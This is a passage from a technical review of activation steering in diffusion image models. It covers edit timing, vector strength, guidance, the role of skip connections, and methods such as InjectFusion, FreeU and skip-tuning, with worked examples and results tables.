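| Middle, $0.6T$ to $0.2T$ | 35% | 93% | +0.021 | 0.385 |
| Final, $0.2T$ to 0 | 23% | 78% | +0.006 | 0.114 |

The layout edit worked well in the early steps and hardly at all afterwards, given that random placement would put the object in the correct quarter 25% of the time. In one middle-stage example, the edit was supposed to put a book at the top left of a scene mostly filled by a large book. The large book stayed where it was, and a teacup at the top left turned into a book.

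The style edit worked best in the middle denoising steps. Early style vectors rearranged the scene without giving it the intended style, which explains the high LPIPS. Final-stage vectors changed only small textures. Their success rate was still 78% because any increase in similarity counted as a success, but their average increase was less than a third of that from middle-stage vectors.

Tinaz and colleagues used a strength of 4,000 for early layout edits, 400 for middle ones and 1,000 for final ones, so the early edits may have worked partly because they were stronger. Timing probably still matters more, because the middle-stage edits already distorted the pictures visibly without moving the objects. Tinaz and colleagues suspect that early edits need so much strength because skip connections and the unprompted run let information bypass the edited layer.

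#### Predictable is not the same as settled

Tinaz and colleagues could also predict the layout from bottleneck features recorded during the very first step, before the predicted image showed anything recognisable. They scored the predictions by intersection over union, the area shared by the predicted and actual object regions divided by the total area they cover together. The average score was about 0.26 at the first step, a rough match, and levelled off by the middle of the run.

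This early predictability seems to conflict with the theory, in which the outcome is still open near $T$. The two differ because Tinaz and colleagues used the deterministic DDIM sampler, which makes the layout predictable in principle from the start, while Khilar's restarts added fresh noise, which can still change the result. Some of the early predictability may also come from the prompt alone, since a sky, for example, is usually at the top. Even a predictable layout can be easy to change, as the 80% success rate of the early edits shows.

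#### Comparing features across time

Using separate autoencoders makes it hard to follow one feature through the run, because feature 1,722 at the middle step has no fixed counterpart at the first step. Tinaz and colleagues matched features between stages by the similarity of their associated words. A poor match could make a style vector fail for reasons unrelated to timing.

*SharedSAE* (2026) avoids the matching by training a single sparse autoencoder for many attention blocks and all denoising steps of a U-Net, so the same feature can be located and edited at any of these blocks or steps. It also finds that the way a model represents a concept shifts between blocks and timesteps. It uses one set of located features to erase objects, nudity and artistic styles.

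Khilar's work includes a related test on an artificial problem with six Gaussian classes, where the exact answer is known. The task was to correct a model that produced the classes in the wrong proportions by adding a small push from a classifier at each step. With one choice of dividing line between high and low noise, pushing only at the higher levels achieved 79% of the full correction, and pushing only at the lower levels achieved 43%. Neither half was enough alone, so an edit confined to one part of a critical window can lose some of its effect even when most of the decision happens there.

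## How strong should the vector be at each step?

An editing interval sets when to add the vector, but not how strongly. An edit can use a different vector at every step or the same one throughout. The right multiplier also depends on the number of sampling steps and on classifier-free guidance.

### One vector per step or one for all steps

Kwon and colleagues compared the separate shifts that Asyrp's network $f_t$ computes with two averages:

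$$\Delta h_t^{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Delta h_t^{(i)}, \qquad \Delta h^{\text{global}} = \frac{1}{T_e}\sum_{t}\Delta h_t^{\text{mean}}$$

The mean direction is an average over $N = 20$ images but still changes from step to step. The global direction is also averaged over the $T_e$ edited steps, which leaves a single 8×8×512 map for the whole run. Averaging barely changed familiar face edits, but it made small differences to edits further from the training photographs, such as the Pixar style.

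Kwon and colleagues also used example pictures, not scores, to rank three ways of training a direction. They judged $f_t$ and separately optimised vectors for each step about equally good, and a single optimised vector slightly worse because it sometimes altered details such as the hair. The single vector trained about as quickly as $f_t$. Separate vectors took longer, and those for high timesteps needed higher learning rates.

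The distance between $\Delta h_t$ and the global direction grew as denoising proceeded. This may explain why the Pixar edit is more sensitive to averaging, since it continues to lower timesteps than a smile edit. But the distance can grow because one vector gets longer or because it changes direction, and the measurement doesn't distinguish between these causes.

A calculation by Wang and colleagues shows why the best direction might turn. Suppose two groups of images form Gaussian clusters with the same covariance $\Sigma$, and $d$ is the difference between their centres. At noise level $\sigma$, the evidence for one group over the other rises fastest along

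$$v_\sigma \propto (\Sigma + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} d.$$

At low noise, this direction gives more weight to features that vary little within each group, because a small change in such a feature is strong evidence. At high noise, $\sigma^2$ is much larger than $\Sigma$, and the direction approaches the plain difference $d$. For example, suppose two features differ equally between the groups but have variances of 1 and 0.01 within each group. The best direction at $\sigma = 0.1$ then has a cosine similarity of 0.90 with the best direction at $\sigma = 1$, but only 0.72 with the one at $\sigma = 10$. Wang and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a U-Net's activations, where directions from low noise were closer to those from intermediate noise than to those from high noise.

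Using the same vector at every timestep often works well enough. *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?* (2026) steers Stable Diffusion 1.5 towards a more even mix of men and women. Its error measure is 0 for an even split and about 0.71 if everyone has the same gender. The unmodified model scored 0.564, compared with 0.094 using separate vectors for each timestep and 0.08 using a single vector derived from five timesteps. *SHIFT* (2026) computes its vectors for a diffusion transformer at the first step and reuses them at all the others.

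### Rescaling for the number of steps

Asyrp adds its vector at every edited step, so a sampler with more steps adds it more often. Kwon and colleagues trained $f_t$ with $S = 40$ steps but usually generated pictures with $\tilde S = 1000$. They kept the sum of the added vectors constant by using

$$\Delta\tilde h_t = \frac{S}{\tilde S}\,\Delta h_t,$$

which multiplies each vector by $40/1000 = 0.04$. A smile edit from $t = 1000$ to $t = 513$ covers 20 steps of the short sampler and 488 of the long one, and $488 \times 0.04 \approx 19.5$. The two samplers produced smiles of similar strength. The long one gave cleaner pictures, but took 40 seconds per picture instead of 1.5.

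The same formula would multiply the vector by 10 for a four-step sampler and by 40 for a one-step sampler. Kwon and colleagues demonstrated the rule only at 40 steps and at 1,000, where it shrinks the vector. It may not work with so few steps, for two reasons. Such a long vector may push the activation far outside the range the decoder was trained on. The rule also keeps the sum of the vectors constant, but the effect of that sum depends on the timesteps at which the vectors are added. A shift $\delta$ in the noise estimate moves the predicted clean image by $s_t\,\delta$, and $s_t$ falls from 157 at $t = 1000$ to 17 at $t = 750$. A four-step sampler makes half of its smile edit at $t = 1000$, while a 40-step sampler makes a twentieth of its edit there.

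The table gives the sum of these shifts for evenly spaced timesteps, assuming that the original 40-step vector shifts the noise estimate by the same $\delta$ at every step and that the response is linear. The last column gives the total for a symmetric edit without rescaling.

| Sampling steps | Asyrp's multiplier | Edited steps | Total shift, asymmetric | Total shift, symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
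| 1,000 | 0.04 | 488 | 690 δ | 154 δ |
| 40 | 1 | 20 | 770 δ | 154 δ |
| 4 | 10 | 2 | 1,750 δ | 154 δ |
| 1 | 40 | 1 | 6,300 δ | 157 δ |

Asyrp's rule works well between 40 and 1,000 steps but gives too large a multiplier below 40. Matching the 40-step total would take a multiplier of about 4.4 at four steps and 4.9 at one step, instead of the rule's 10 and 40. These values are only starting points for a search, because a model trained to work in a few steps may have different activations and need a newly computed vector.

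The symmetric total barely depends on the number of steps, so a symmetric edit needs no rescaling. Meral, Oktay and colleagues (2026) support this with an experiment on a diffusion transformer in *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*. They fitted vectors that reproduce the effects of reinforcement learning on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, including higher scores from a model of human preferences. They fitted the vectors with 40 sampling steps and used them unchanged with 20 and 28. Across these step counts and several guidance scales, the vectors kept 90% to 96% of the improvement in preference score. They didn't test step counts as low as four.

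### What guidance does to the strength

Classifier-free guidance can multiply a steering vector's effect several times. If the vector shifts the prompted noise estimate by $\delta_c$ and the unprompted one by $\delta_\varnothing$, the guided estimate moves by

$$w\,\delta_c + (1-w)\,\delta_\varnothing = \delta_\varnothing + w\,(\delta_c - \delta_\varnothing).$$

Equal shifts in both runs therefore pass through unchanged, while a shift in only the prompted run is multiplied by $w$. A user who steers only the prompted run and lowers $w$ from 7.5 to 3 also reduces the steering by 60%.

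Adding the vector to both runs is safe only if they respond almost identically, because guidance amplifies any difference between them. The same vector can easily have different effects in the two runs, since their activations differ. At $w = 7.5$, if the prompted run shifts by $\delta$ and the unprompted run by $0.9\,\delta$, the guided output shifts by $1.65\,\delta$. If the unprompted run instead shifts by $1.2\,\delta$, the guided output shifts by $-0.3\,\delta$, slightly opposite to the intended direction.

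Published methods handle this in different ways:

- *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?* adds the vector only to the prompted run, so guidance multiplies its effect by $w$.
- Meral and colleagues fit separate vectors for the two runs.
- Wang and colleagues use a third run, which has both the prompt and the vector, and give steering its own scale.

In Meral and colleagues' tests, vectors fitted for the prompted run alone recovered more of the improvement than the full set of prompted and unprompted vectors. Adding only the unprompted vectors from the full set made the scores worse than no steering. The prompted and unprompted vectors point in similar directions, and guidance subtracts the unprompted estimate, so the unprompted vectors partly cancel the prompted ones.

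Wang and colleagues' formula for Stable Diffusion 1.5 is

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\varnothing + 7.5\,(\epsilon_c - \epsilon_\varnothing) + 4\,(\epsilon_s - \epsilon_c),$$

where $\epsilon_\varnothing$, $\epsilon_c$ and $\epsilon_s$ are the unprompted, prompted and steered estimates. If the vector shifts the prompted estimate by $\delta$, the total shift is $4\,\delta$ whatever the guidance scale. The cost is three U-Net runs per step instead of two. They used this formula to blur backgrounds, with a vector learned from photographs with sharp and blurred backgrounds. Over 100 pictures, the background became 27.6% less sharp on average, and the ratio of foreground to background sharpness rose from 2.25 to 2.58.

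### Fading the edit in

Strength can also vary smoothly during sampling. Wu and Summa (2026), in *SteeringDiffusion*, keep an edit close to zero in the early steps, when the model forms the layout, and increase it towards the end. They use it to give pictures an artistic style while keeping their content. At each edited layer, the change is

$$\Delta h = s\,f(t)\,\big(\gamma \odot \tilde h + \beta\big).$$

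Here $\tilde h$ is the normalised activation, $\beta$ is an added vector, and $\gamma$ rescales each channel separately, so the method combines activation addition with multiplication. The gate $f(t)$ is a fixed S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. The user sets the overall strength $s$, and $s = 0$ gives exactly the original model.

A small network computes $\gamma$ and $\beta$ from the prompt. It compresses the prompt to 16 numbers by default, then expands these into values for nine blocks in the middle and decoder of the U-Net. The network has 0.88 million trainable weights, about 0.1% as many as the frozen U-Net. Training on about 250 pictures in one style took 20 minutes on one graphics card.

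Wu and Summa compared their method with LoRA, which learns small additions to the model's weights. They measured content preservation as the CLIP similarity between the edited and original pictures, and style shift as the increase in similarity to reference pictures in the style. The table compares the two methods for Art Nouveau at similar levels of preservation.

| Strength $s$ | Preservation: SteeringDiffusion | Preservation: LoRA | Style shift: SteeringDiffusion | Style shift: LoRA |
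|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.974 | 0.972 | 0.0125 | 0.0094 |
| 1.0 | 0.931 | 0.930 | 0.0240 | 0.0170 |
| 1.5 | 0.867 | 0.877 | 0.0449 | 0.0249 |

At the same level of preservation, steering changed the style at least a third more than LoRA did. The 80% advantage in the last row is less certain, because LoRA preserved slightly more of the original there. In all four styles tested, raising $s$ always strengthened the style and preserved less of the original. The larger model SDXL showed the same pattern in two styles.

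Removing the gate disrupted the content at high strengths, and raising $s$ no longer had a consistent effect. This supports gradually strengthening a style edit during sampling, but it doesn't show that style edits work best in the last steps. Tinaz and colleagues found that their style vectors worked best in the middle of sampling. Wu and Summa tested only artistic styles and used no human raters.

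### Different edits for high and low noise

Wang and colleagues' full method, NA-RFM, corrects the predicted image directly at high noise and adds a steering vector at intermediate and low noise.

The high-noise correction needs only the average image and the principal components of the target class and of the whole dataset. From these, simple formulas estimate the clean image twice, once as if the picture belonged to the target class, $D_c$, and once as if it could be anything, $D_{\text{all}}$. With $\tilde x_t$ denoting the noisy image on the clean image's scale, the target estimate is

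$$D_c(\tilde x_t) = \mu_c + \sum_j \frac{\nu_j}{\nu_j + \sigma^2}\,\langle u_j,\, \tilde x_t - \mu_c\rangle\,u_j,$$

where $\mu_c$ is the average image of the class, $u_j$ are its principal components and $\nu_j$ their variances. The sampler adds $\lambda\,(D_c - D_{\text{all}})$ to $P_t$. When the noise is very strong, the fractions are close to zero and the correction is roughly the difference between the two average images. For frogs, this might be little more than a blurry patch of colour in the middle.

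Below a chosen noise level, the sampler also adds the class vector $v$, which has length 1:

$$h' = h + r\,\|h\|\,v$$

Multiplying by $\|h\|$ keeps the edit in proportion to the activation, whose size can change from step to step. The sampler then multiplies the resulting change in the predicted image by an amplification factor. For CIFAR-10, $r = 1$ and the factor is 2, so the added vector is as long as the activation, and the sampler doubles its effect. Finally, the sampler recomputes the noise estimate from the corrected image, which makes the edit symmetric.

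On the CIFAR-10 schedule, the high-noise correction runs from $t = 1000$ to about $t = 495$, and the vector acts from about $t = 700$ to the end. The next table compares the parts with each other and with TFG, a method that uses a classifier's gradients during sampling.

| Method | Intended class | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| High-noise correction, λ = 3 | 62% | 99 |
| High-noise correction, λ = 8 | 80% | 120 |
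| Steering vector only | 94.8% | 40.3 |
| Both, λ = 3 | 96.6% | 41.4 |
| TFG | 77.1% | 73.9 |

The vector does most of the work here. The correction adds less than two points of accuracy and slightly worsens FID.

On four ImageNet classes, NA-RFM produced the intended class in 75.8% of pictures and TFG in 59.8%. The best settings varied a lot by class, with an amplification factor of 4 for hamsters and 12 for tandem bicycles, which used no high-noise correction. After about 25 minutes of preparation, NA-RFM took 7.9 seconds per picture, compared with 79.7 for TFG. NA-RFM needs labelled examples of the target, whereas TFG needs a classifier that already recognises it.

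Wang and colleagues varied which denoising steps they edited on CIFAR-10, using only the steering vector. Editing all 100 steps gave 94.3% accuracy, the last 50 alone gave 90.2%, and the first 50 alone gave 24.2%, where chance is 10%. The poor result for early steps may not hold for other vectors, because they learned this one from images with little noise, and such directions match high-noise activations poorly.

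Shortening the late interval lowered accuracy steadily, to 75.6% with the last 30 steps, 60.8% with 20 and 35.2% with 10. Shorter intervals also meant adding the vector fewer times, so part of the drop may come from a smaller total edit. In Khilar's restarts on the same dataset, a picture's class was usually settled before the last 20 steps, which makes the 60.8% result surprisingly high. Evidently, a vector with the same norm as the activation can still change the class that late.

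### How over-strong edits fail

Adding a very long vector produces activations unlike any the decoder received in training, which can distort the decoder's output. The next denoising step then starts from a distorted image, so the distortion can grow even if the vector stays the same.

A vector that is too strong can visibly damage the image. In *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*, stronger vectors generally made the mix of people more even, but the strongest ones produced artifacts. In Wu and Summa's SDXL test with the ukiyo-e style of Japanese prints, raising $s$ from 1.0 to 1.5 doubled the style shift, but content preservation fell from 0.777 to 0.698 and similarity to the prompt fell from 0.291 to 0.265.

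Increasing the strength past some point can also weaken the intended attribute. Wu and Summa saw this most clearly with a variant of LoRA. When they raised its strength from 1.25 to 1.5, the images moved further from the originals (LPIPS distance rose from 0.377 to 0.489) but became less like the target style (style shift fell from 0.035 to 0.027). LoRA changes weights instead of activations, but a steering vector could fail in the same way if the distortion hides the attribute.

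The damage a vector does depends on its direction as well as its length, so a strength that is safe for one direction may be far too much for another. Meral and colleagues replaced each of their fitted vectors with a random one of the same length. The fitted vectors raised the preference score by 1.4 points, and the random ones lowered it by 4.7. Meral and colleagues added vectors after every block of the network, so this result isn't directly comparable with the milder effect of random vectors at a U-Net's bottleneck.

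Classifier accuracy can improve while image quality gets worse. When Wang and colleagues raised the high-noise correction from $\lambda = 3$ to $\lambda = 8$, accuracy improved by 18 points but FID got worse by 21. Tuning the strength on accuracy alone would have favored $\lambda = 8$ despite its worse images.

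## How do skip connections bypass a bottleneck edit?

A vector added at the bottleneck changes only one of the decoder's two inputs. The encoder has already computed the other input, the skip features, so they still encode the unedited image for the rest of that denoising step. The next step starts from a slightly changed image, and from then on both inputs reflect the edit.

### Two paths within one step

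Write $g_t$ for all the skip features at timestep $t$ taken together. The noise estimate is then a function of two things, and a bottleneck edit changes the first:

$$\epsilon = \text{Dec}(h_t,\, g_t) \quad\longrightarrow\quad \tilde\epsilon = \text{Dec}(h_t + \Delta h_t,\, g_t)$$

A convolution over the joined maps adds up weighted channels from both. An invented decoder with one number per path shows the basic arithmetic:

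$$\text{output} = 0.2\,h + 0.8\,g$$

Suppose $h$ and $g$ are both 0 for a neutral face and 1 for a smiling one. Raising $h$ from 0 to 1 gives an output of 0.2, a fifth of a smile, because $g$ is still 0. A full smile in one step would need $h = 5$, far outside the range the decoder was trained on.

Real decoder blocks also normalise their inputs, apply nonlinear functions and merge skip features at several sizes, so no single pair of weights describes them. The weights can differ between attributes, so the weight on $h$ might be large for a smile and close to zero for the wallpaper behind the face.

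At high noise levels, the skip connections can supply most of the output. At $t = 1000$, the correct noise estimate is almost identical to $x_t$, which the skip connections can copy. Only a tiny part of the estimate depends on what the picture will show. But $P_t$ greatly magnifies any change in the estimate at that timestep, so even a small contribution from the bottleneck can change the predicted picture.

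### How the edit gets into the skip features

In a multi-step version of the toy model, the encoder copies the image $x$ into both $h$ and $g$, and each output becomes the next $x$. The image starts as a neutral face, $x = 0$, and the edit adds 1 to $h$ at every step.

| Step | $h$ after the edit | $g$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
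| 4 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

The face has a full smile by the fifth step, without $h$ exceeding 1.8. The skip features help produce most of that smile, because from the second step on they carry the smile that earlier edits produced.

In the toy model, later steps preserve the change exactly, but a real network may shrink or amplify it. If each step multiplies the change already present by $r$, the result after ten steps is as follows.

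| $r$ | Edit at the first step only | Edit at all ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.08 | 1.3 |
| 1.0 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| 1.1 | 0.47 | 3.2 |

In the two-cluster model of smiling and neutral faces, $r$ is below 1 at high noise. Once the clusters separate, $r$ rises above 1 for images that still lie between them, then falls below 1 again when an image is near one centre. A single early edit therefore fades before the sampler determines whether the face will smile, but repeated edits keep renewing the change.

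This feedback also affects Asyrp's asymmetric update. Asyrp computes $D_t$ without the vector, but from an $x_t$ that all the earlier edits have altered, so $D_t$ is unaffected by the edits only at the first edited step. Yong-Hyun Park and colleagues needed only one edit per picture because they changed $x_t$ itself, which feeds both paths.

### Swapping the bottleneck between two pictures

Adding a vector leaves most of $h_t$ in place. Replacing $h_t$ altogether is a harsher test of what the bottleneck controls.

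Haas and colleagues generated two faces and swapped their bottleneck activations at every timestep, keeping each face's starting noise and the noise added at each step. High-level features such as apparent gender swapped, but the backgrounds did not. They concluded that h-space, the space of bottleneck activations, is "not a complete latent representation", since the same activations can produce different images.

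In a similar experiment with photographs, Jeong and colleagues inverted two to noise, then regenerated the first while replacing its $h_t$ with the second's at each step. The result showed the person from the second photograph with the background and colours of the first, but it was badly distorted.

The difference in quality may come from the update rule, because Haas and colleagues used the symmetric rule, which is weaker than the asymmetric rule Jeong and colleagues used. The sampler may also contribute, because the one Haas and colleagues usually used adds fresh noise, which gives later steps more chance to repair errors. Both groups judged the swaps from example pictures, and neither tested these explanations.

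The skip features change at every step as the picture changes. In the toy model, replacing $h$ at every step leaves $0.8^n$ of the original person after $n$ steps, or 11% after ten. If $h$ doesn't affect the background, though, the encoder extracts the original background from the noisy image at each step, and the skip connections pass it on. Part of the image can therefore survive a swap even though every activation in the network has changed.

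### InjectFusion

Jeong and colleagues turned the swap into an image-mixing method called InjectFusion. It takes the starting noise $x_T$ from an original image and bottleneck activations from a content image. It needs no captions or training.

To diagnose the distortion, Jeong and colleagues first computed, across many images, the correlation between the norm (length) of the bottleneck activation, $\|h_t\|$, and the norm of the skip features that meet $h_t$ at the first decoder layer. The correlation was roughly 0.3 or more when both came from the same image, and strongest near $t = T$, but about zero when they came from different images. They inferred that a mixed activation should keep the norm of the one it replaces.

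They therefore rescale the content activation to the length of $h_t$ and mix the two by spherical interpolation (Slerp):

$$\tilde h_t = \frac{\sin((1-\gamma)\theta)}{\sin\theta}\,h_t + \frac{\sin(\gamma\theta)}{\sin\theta}\,\frac{\|h_t\|}{\|h_t^{\text{content}}\|}\,h_t^{\text{content}}$$

Here $\theta$ is the angle between the two activations and $\gamma$ runs from 0 (all original) to 1 (all content). The result always has length $\|h_t\|$. Linear mixing would shorten it. For example, linearly mixing two perpendicular activations of length 1 with $\gamma = 0.5$ gives a result of length 0.71.

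#### Changing the skip features to match

Slerp still leaves $g_t$ unedited within the step. Jeong and colleagues' second component, latent calibration, gets around this by turning the bottleneck edit into a change of the noisy image:

1. Compute the noise estimate with the mixed activation, and another without it.
2. Compute the predicted clean image from each. Rescale the edited prediction so that its pixel values have the same standard deviation as the ordinary one's.
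3. Let $dP$ be the change in the predicted image and $d\epsilon$ the change in the noise estimate. Add this shift to the noisy image:

$$dx = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,dP + \omega\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,d\epsilon$$

4. Run the network on $x_t + dx$ with no bottleneck edit, and take an ordinary sampling step.

Without the rescaling in the second step, $\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,d\epsilon$ would equal $-\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,dP$, and the shift would simplify to $dx = (1-\omega)\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,dP$. A noisy image contains $\sqrt{\alpha_t}$ times the clean one, so this shift would move the clean part by $1-\omega$ times the change in the prediction, or 70% of it with the default $\omega = 0.3$. The encoder then computes both $h_t$ and $g_t$ from the shifted image, so they are consistent with each other.

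In example pictures, calibration restored the original's makeup and hair colour while keeping the injected face. Raising $\omega$ preserved more of the original but made the face less like the content image. Some of the benefit may therefore come from a weaker edit rather than better-matched skip features. Calibration also requires an extra pass through the network at each edited step.

#### Which picture each attribute comes from

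Jeong and colleagues asked 50 people to look at mixed faces and choose which source picture each attribute came from.

| Attribute | Content image (supplies $h$) | Original image (supplies $x_T$) |
|---|---|---|
| Glasses | 94% | 6% |
| Jawline | 75% | 25% |
| Nose | 72% | 28% |
| Expression | 63% | 37% |
| Eyes | 56% | 44% |
| Makeup | 9% | 91% |
| Skin colour | 6% | 94% |
| Hair colour | 4% | 96% |

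An automatic comparison with CLIP gave the same result, and also showed that baldness came from the content image and that hairstyle and beards came from the original. So the bottleneck mostly controls the shape of the face, and the original image supplies its colours. Which features come from which image depends on the training data. In a model trained on bedrooms, for example, the position of the bed came from the content image.

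The experiments don't fully support the stronger claim in an earlier version of the paper, *Training-free Style Transfer Emerges from h-space in Diffusion models* (2023), that h-space contains the content and the skip connections convey the style. The original image contributes its starting noise, which reaches the decoder through both the bottleneck and the skip connections. When Jeong and colleagues mixed the skip features of two images instead of their bottleneck features, they got no meaningful results.

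#### How well it works

Jeong and colleagues compared three ways of mixing the activations on 5,000 pairs of celebrity portraits. Identity similarity is the ArcFace similarity between the result and the content image, and Gram loss measures how much the style differs from the original's.

| Mixing rule | FID (lower is better) | Identity similarity (higher is better) | Gram loss (lower is better) |
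|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, $h_t + h_t^{\text{content}}$ | 49.9 | 0.358 | 0.0415 |
| Linear interpolation | 36.9 | 0.404 | 0.0318 |
| Slerp | 32.1 | 0.439 | 0.0310 |

Ninety people compared results from InjectFusion and older methods, and chose which looked more natural while reflecting both source images. InjectFusion got 60% of the votes against Swapping Autoencoder and 66% against StyleMapGAN in a test that injected only part of the face. For transferring artistic styles, it got 58%, and its two competitors got about 21% each. The competitors were all trained for image mixing or style transfer.

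By default, InjectFusion mixes with $\gamma = 0.3$ from $t = 1000$ to $t = 400$. When Jeong and colleagues kept the total injection fixed but concentrated it in the early steps, the pictures looked more realistic but less like the content image. Concentrating it in the later steps preserved more content but caused more artifacts. Content images unlike the training data gave meaningless results. Users can restrict the mixing to part of the picture, but only coarsely, because the bottleneck map is small.

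The supplement also gives a formula for how content builds up over the run. If each step passed the mixed activation to the next unchanged, the share of the original $h$ left after $n$ injections would be $(1-\gamma)^n$. With a 50-step sampler, the default interval contains about 30 injections, which would leave 0.002% of $h$ at $\gamma = 0.3$ and even less at $\gamma = 0.6$. The two settings should then give nearly the same face, but the measured resemblance to the content image kept rising until $\gamma$ reached about 0.6.

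The skip connections can explain why part of the original picture survives a bottleneck edit, because they carry unedited features past the bottleneck and keep restoring the original. In the toy decoder, where the bottleneck has a weight of only 0.2, each injection replaces a fraction $0.2\,\gamma$ of the picture. After 30 injections, 16% of the original is left at $\gamma = 0.3$ and 2% at $\gamma = 0.6$. These percentages depend on the toy decoder's invented weights.

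### Do mismatched norms cause the distortion?

Norm matching clearly helps, and the reason seems to be the length itself. Jeong and colleagues found that linear interpolation gives results similar to Slerp if one rescales the mixture to length $\|h_t\|$, so the exact curve between the two activations matters little.

But their experiments show that matching norms isn't enough. At $\gamma = 1$, Slerp returns the content activation rescaled to the original's length, so its norm has exactly the same correlation with the skip features as the original's norm. The pictures are still distorted, and quality already declines beyond $\gamma = 0.6$.

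A correlation is also a poor measure of whether the decoder can handle an activation. Doubling every $h_t$ would leave the correlation unchanged but give the decoder activations twice as long as usual. Excess length may be why the plain sum did worst in the comparison. Its norm correlated with the skip features almost as well as an unedited activation's norm did, but the sum of two perpendicular activations of equal length is 41% longer than either one. A correlation of 0.3 is weak anyway, since one norm then predicts only 9% of the variance in the other.

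A more likely cause is that the two inputs encode conflicting image content. If the bottleneck encodes a face turned to the left and the skip features contain the edges of one turned to the right, rescaling cannot resolve the conflict. Gradual mixing would reduce it by letting the skip features adjust to the bottleneck over several steps, and calibration would reduce it within a single step. So the norm correlation may be one sign of a match that also involves direction and position. An experiment could separate the effects of length and direction by changing the length of $h_t$ while keeping its direction fixed, and then doing the reverse.

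### Rescaling the two paths

Scaling the features on each path can also change the balance between them. *FreeU* (Si, Huang and colleagues, 2023) multiplies the decoder's own features by a factor $b$ and the skip features by a factor $s$ just before the network joins them. In Stable Diffusion, raising $b$ visibly improved the pictures, while changing $s$ made hardly any difference.

FreeU calls the decoder's own features the backbone. After the first decoder block, the backbone already contains skip features from the deeper levels, so it includes more than the bottleneck activation $h$. FreeU's results therefore don't directly measure the bottleneck's influence.

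Their frequency plots showed that skip features contain a large share of high frequencies, meaning edges, textures and noise. Si and colleagues argue that these features help the decoder predict noise during training but lead it to neglect the backbone, which does most of the denoising. FreeU shifts the balance in two ways:

- **Backbone.** It averages the backbone map $u$ over its channels to get a single map $\bar u$ of the picture's rough structure. It then multiplies half of the channels at each location $p$ by
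$$1 + (b-1)\,\frac{\bar u(p) - \min \bar u}{\max \bar u - \min \bar u},$$
which ranges from 1 to $b$. Using a constant factor, or scaling all the channels, made textures too smooth.
- **Skip features.** It applies a Fourier transform, multiplies the frequencies below a threshold by $s < 1$, and transforms back. This counteracts the remaining smoothness.

In a comparison with unmodified Stable Diffusion, 35 people gave FreeU 85% of their votes for image quality and 86% for matching the prompt.

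Skip connections carry fine detail, as summaries of FreeU often say, but they can also carry low-frequency content. FreeU's second operation would be pointless if the skip features had no low frequencies. InjectFusion's results also suggest this, because hair and skin colour, which are smooth over large areas, came from the original image even though the content image supplied the bottleneck. However, the comparison is between different models. Schaerf and colleagues found that swapping the bottleneck in Stable Diffusion barely changes the picture.

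#### Shrinking only the skip features

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Skip-Tuning in Diffusion Sampling*, Ma, Xue and colleagues (2024) got large improvements by multiplying the skip features by a constant below 1, a factor that Si and colleagues had found unimportant. The reduction is strongest next to the bottleneck and usually disappears at the largest feature maps. Ma, Xue and colleagues tested this mainly on EDM, using 64×64 ImageNet images.

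| Network evaluations per picture | Skip factor near the bottleneck | FID before | FID after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.55 | 35.12 | 18.71 |
| 19 | 0.78 | 3.64 | 1.88 |
| 39 | 0.83 | 2.21 | 1.57 |

The gains were much smaller for a latent diffusion model, where FID improved from 4.91 to 4.67 with ten steps. This may help explain why Si and colleagues, who looked at example pictures from Stable Diffusion, saw so little effect. Increasing the skip features can make FID much worse. When Ma, Xue and colleagues let an optimiser choose the factors for the nine-evaluation sampler, some rose above 1 and FID went from 35 to 215.

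"The Surprising Effectiveness of Skip-Tuning in Diffusion Sampling" questions FreeU's frequency-based explanation. Shrinking the skip features made the network's denoising error slightly worse in every frequency band measured, even as FID improved. The error fell only when it was measured on image features from a pretrained vision network. The paper suggests instead that skip connections are shortcuts that keep the U-Net's overall transformation too simple, which matters most when the sampler takes few steps.

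The best time to shrink the skip features depends on the model. In EDM, shrinking them at middle noise levels contributed most to the improvement, and shrinking them more at high noise than at low noise worked slightly better than the reverse. The opposite schedule worked better for the latent diffusion model. Ma, Xue and colleagues attribute this difference to EDM being trained to predict the clean image, while the latent model is trained to predict the noise. Skip connections are useful to a noise predictor at high noise because its input is already almost the correct output.

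Either kind of rescaling should make a bottleneck steering vector stronger relative to the skip features. In the toy decoder, halving the skip features changes the output to $0.2\,h + 0.4\,g$, which raises $h$'s share of the total weight from a fifth to a third. Rescaling also changes unsteered pictures, so a fair test would compare steered and unsteered pictures under the same rescaling.

#### Learned and variable factors

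*InstanceDiffusion* (2024) replaces FreeU's hand-picked scaling factors with a learned factor for each channel in both the backbone and skip paths. It reports that this notably improves images in which the user specifies individual objects.

*Dynamic Importance in Diffusion U-Net for Enhanced Image Synthesis* (2025) varies the weights at each denoising step according to how important each component seems at that step. It argues that FreeU's fixed factors sometimes fail to preserve a subject's identity. Reversing the importance scores usually made the results worse, which supports the ranking. But the reversed weights still mostly beat the unmodified model, so some of the improvement must come from something other than giving important components more weight.

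### Reusing features from earlier steps

Research on faster sampling offers another way to compare the paths. If a path's features can be reused for several steps without harming the image, that path doesn't have to respond to every small change in $x_t$.

*DeepCache* (Ma, Fang and Wang, 2023) stores the U-Net's deep features and reuses them for several steps, recomputing only the shallowest layers and their skip connection. In a latent diffusion model trained on ImageNet, recomputing the deep features every fifth step made sampling 4.1 times as fast and raised FID only from 3.37 to 3.59. Recomputing them less often preserved the main subject but changed details such as the colour of clothing.

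Replacing the stored features with zeros raised FID from 7.36 to 312 on ImageNet and from 9.74 to 193 on CIFAR-10, so the shallow skip connections can't produce a picture alone. The size of the increase is weaker evidence of how much the deep features normally contribute, because the decoder never received all-zero features in training.

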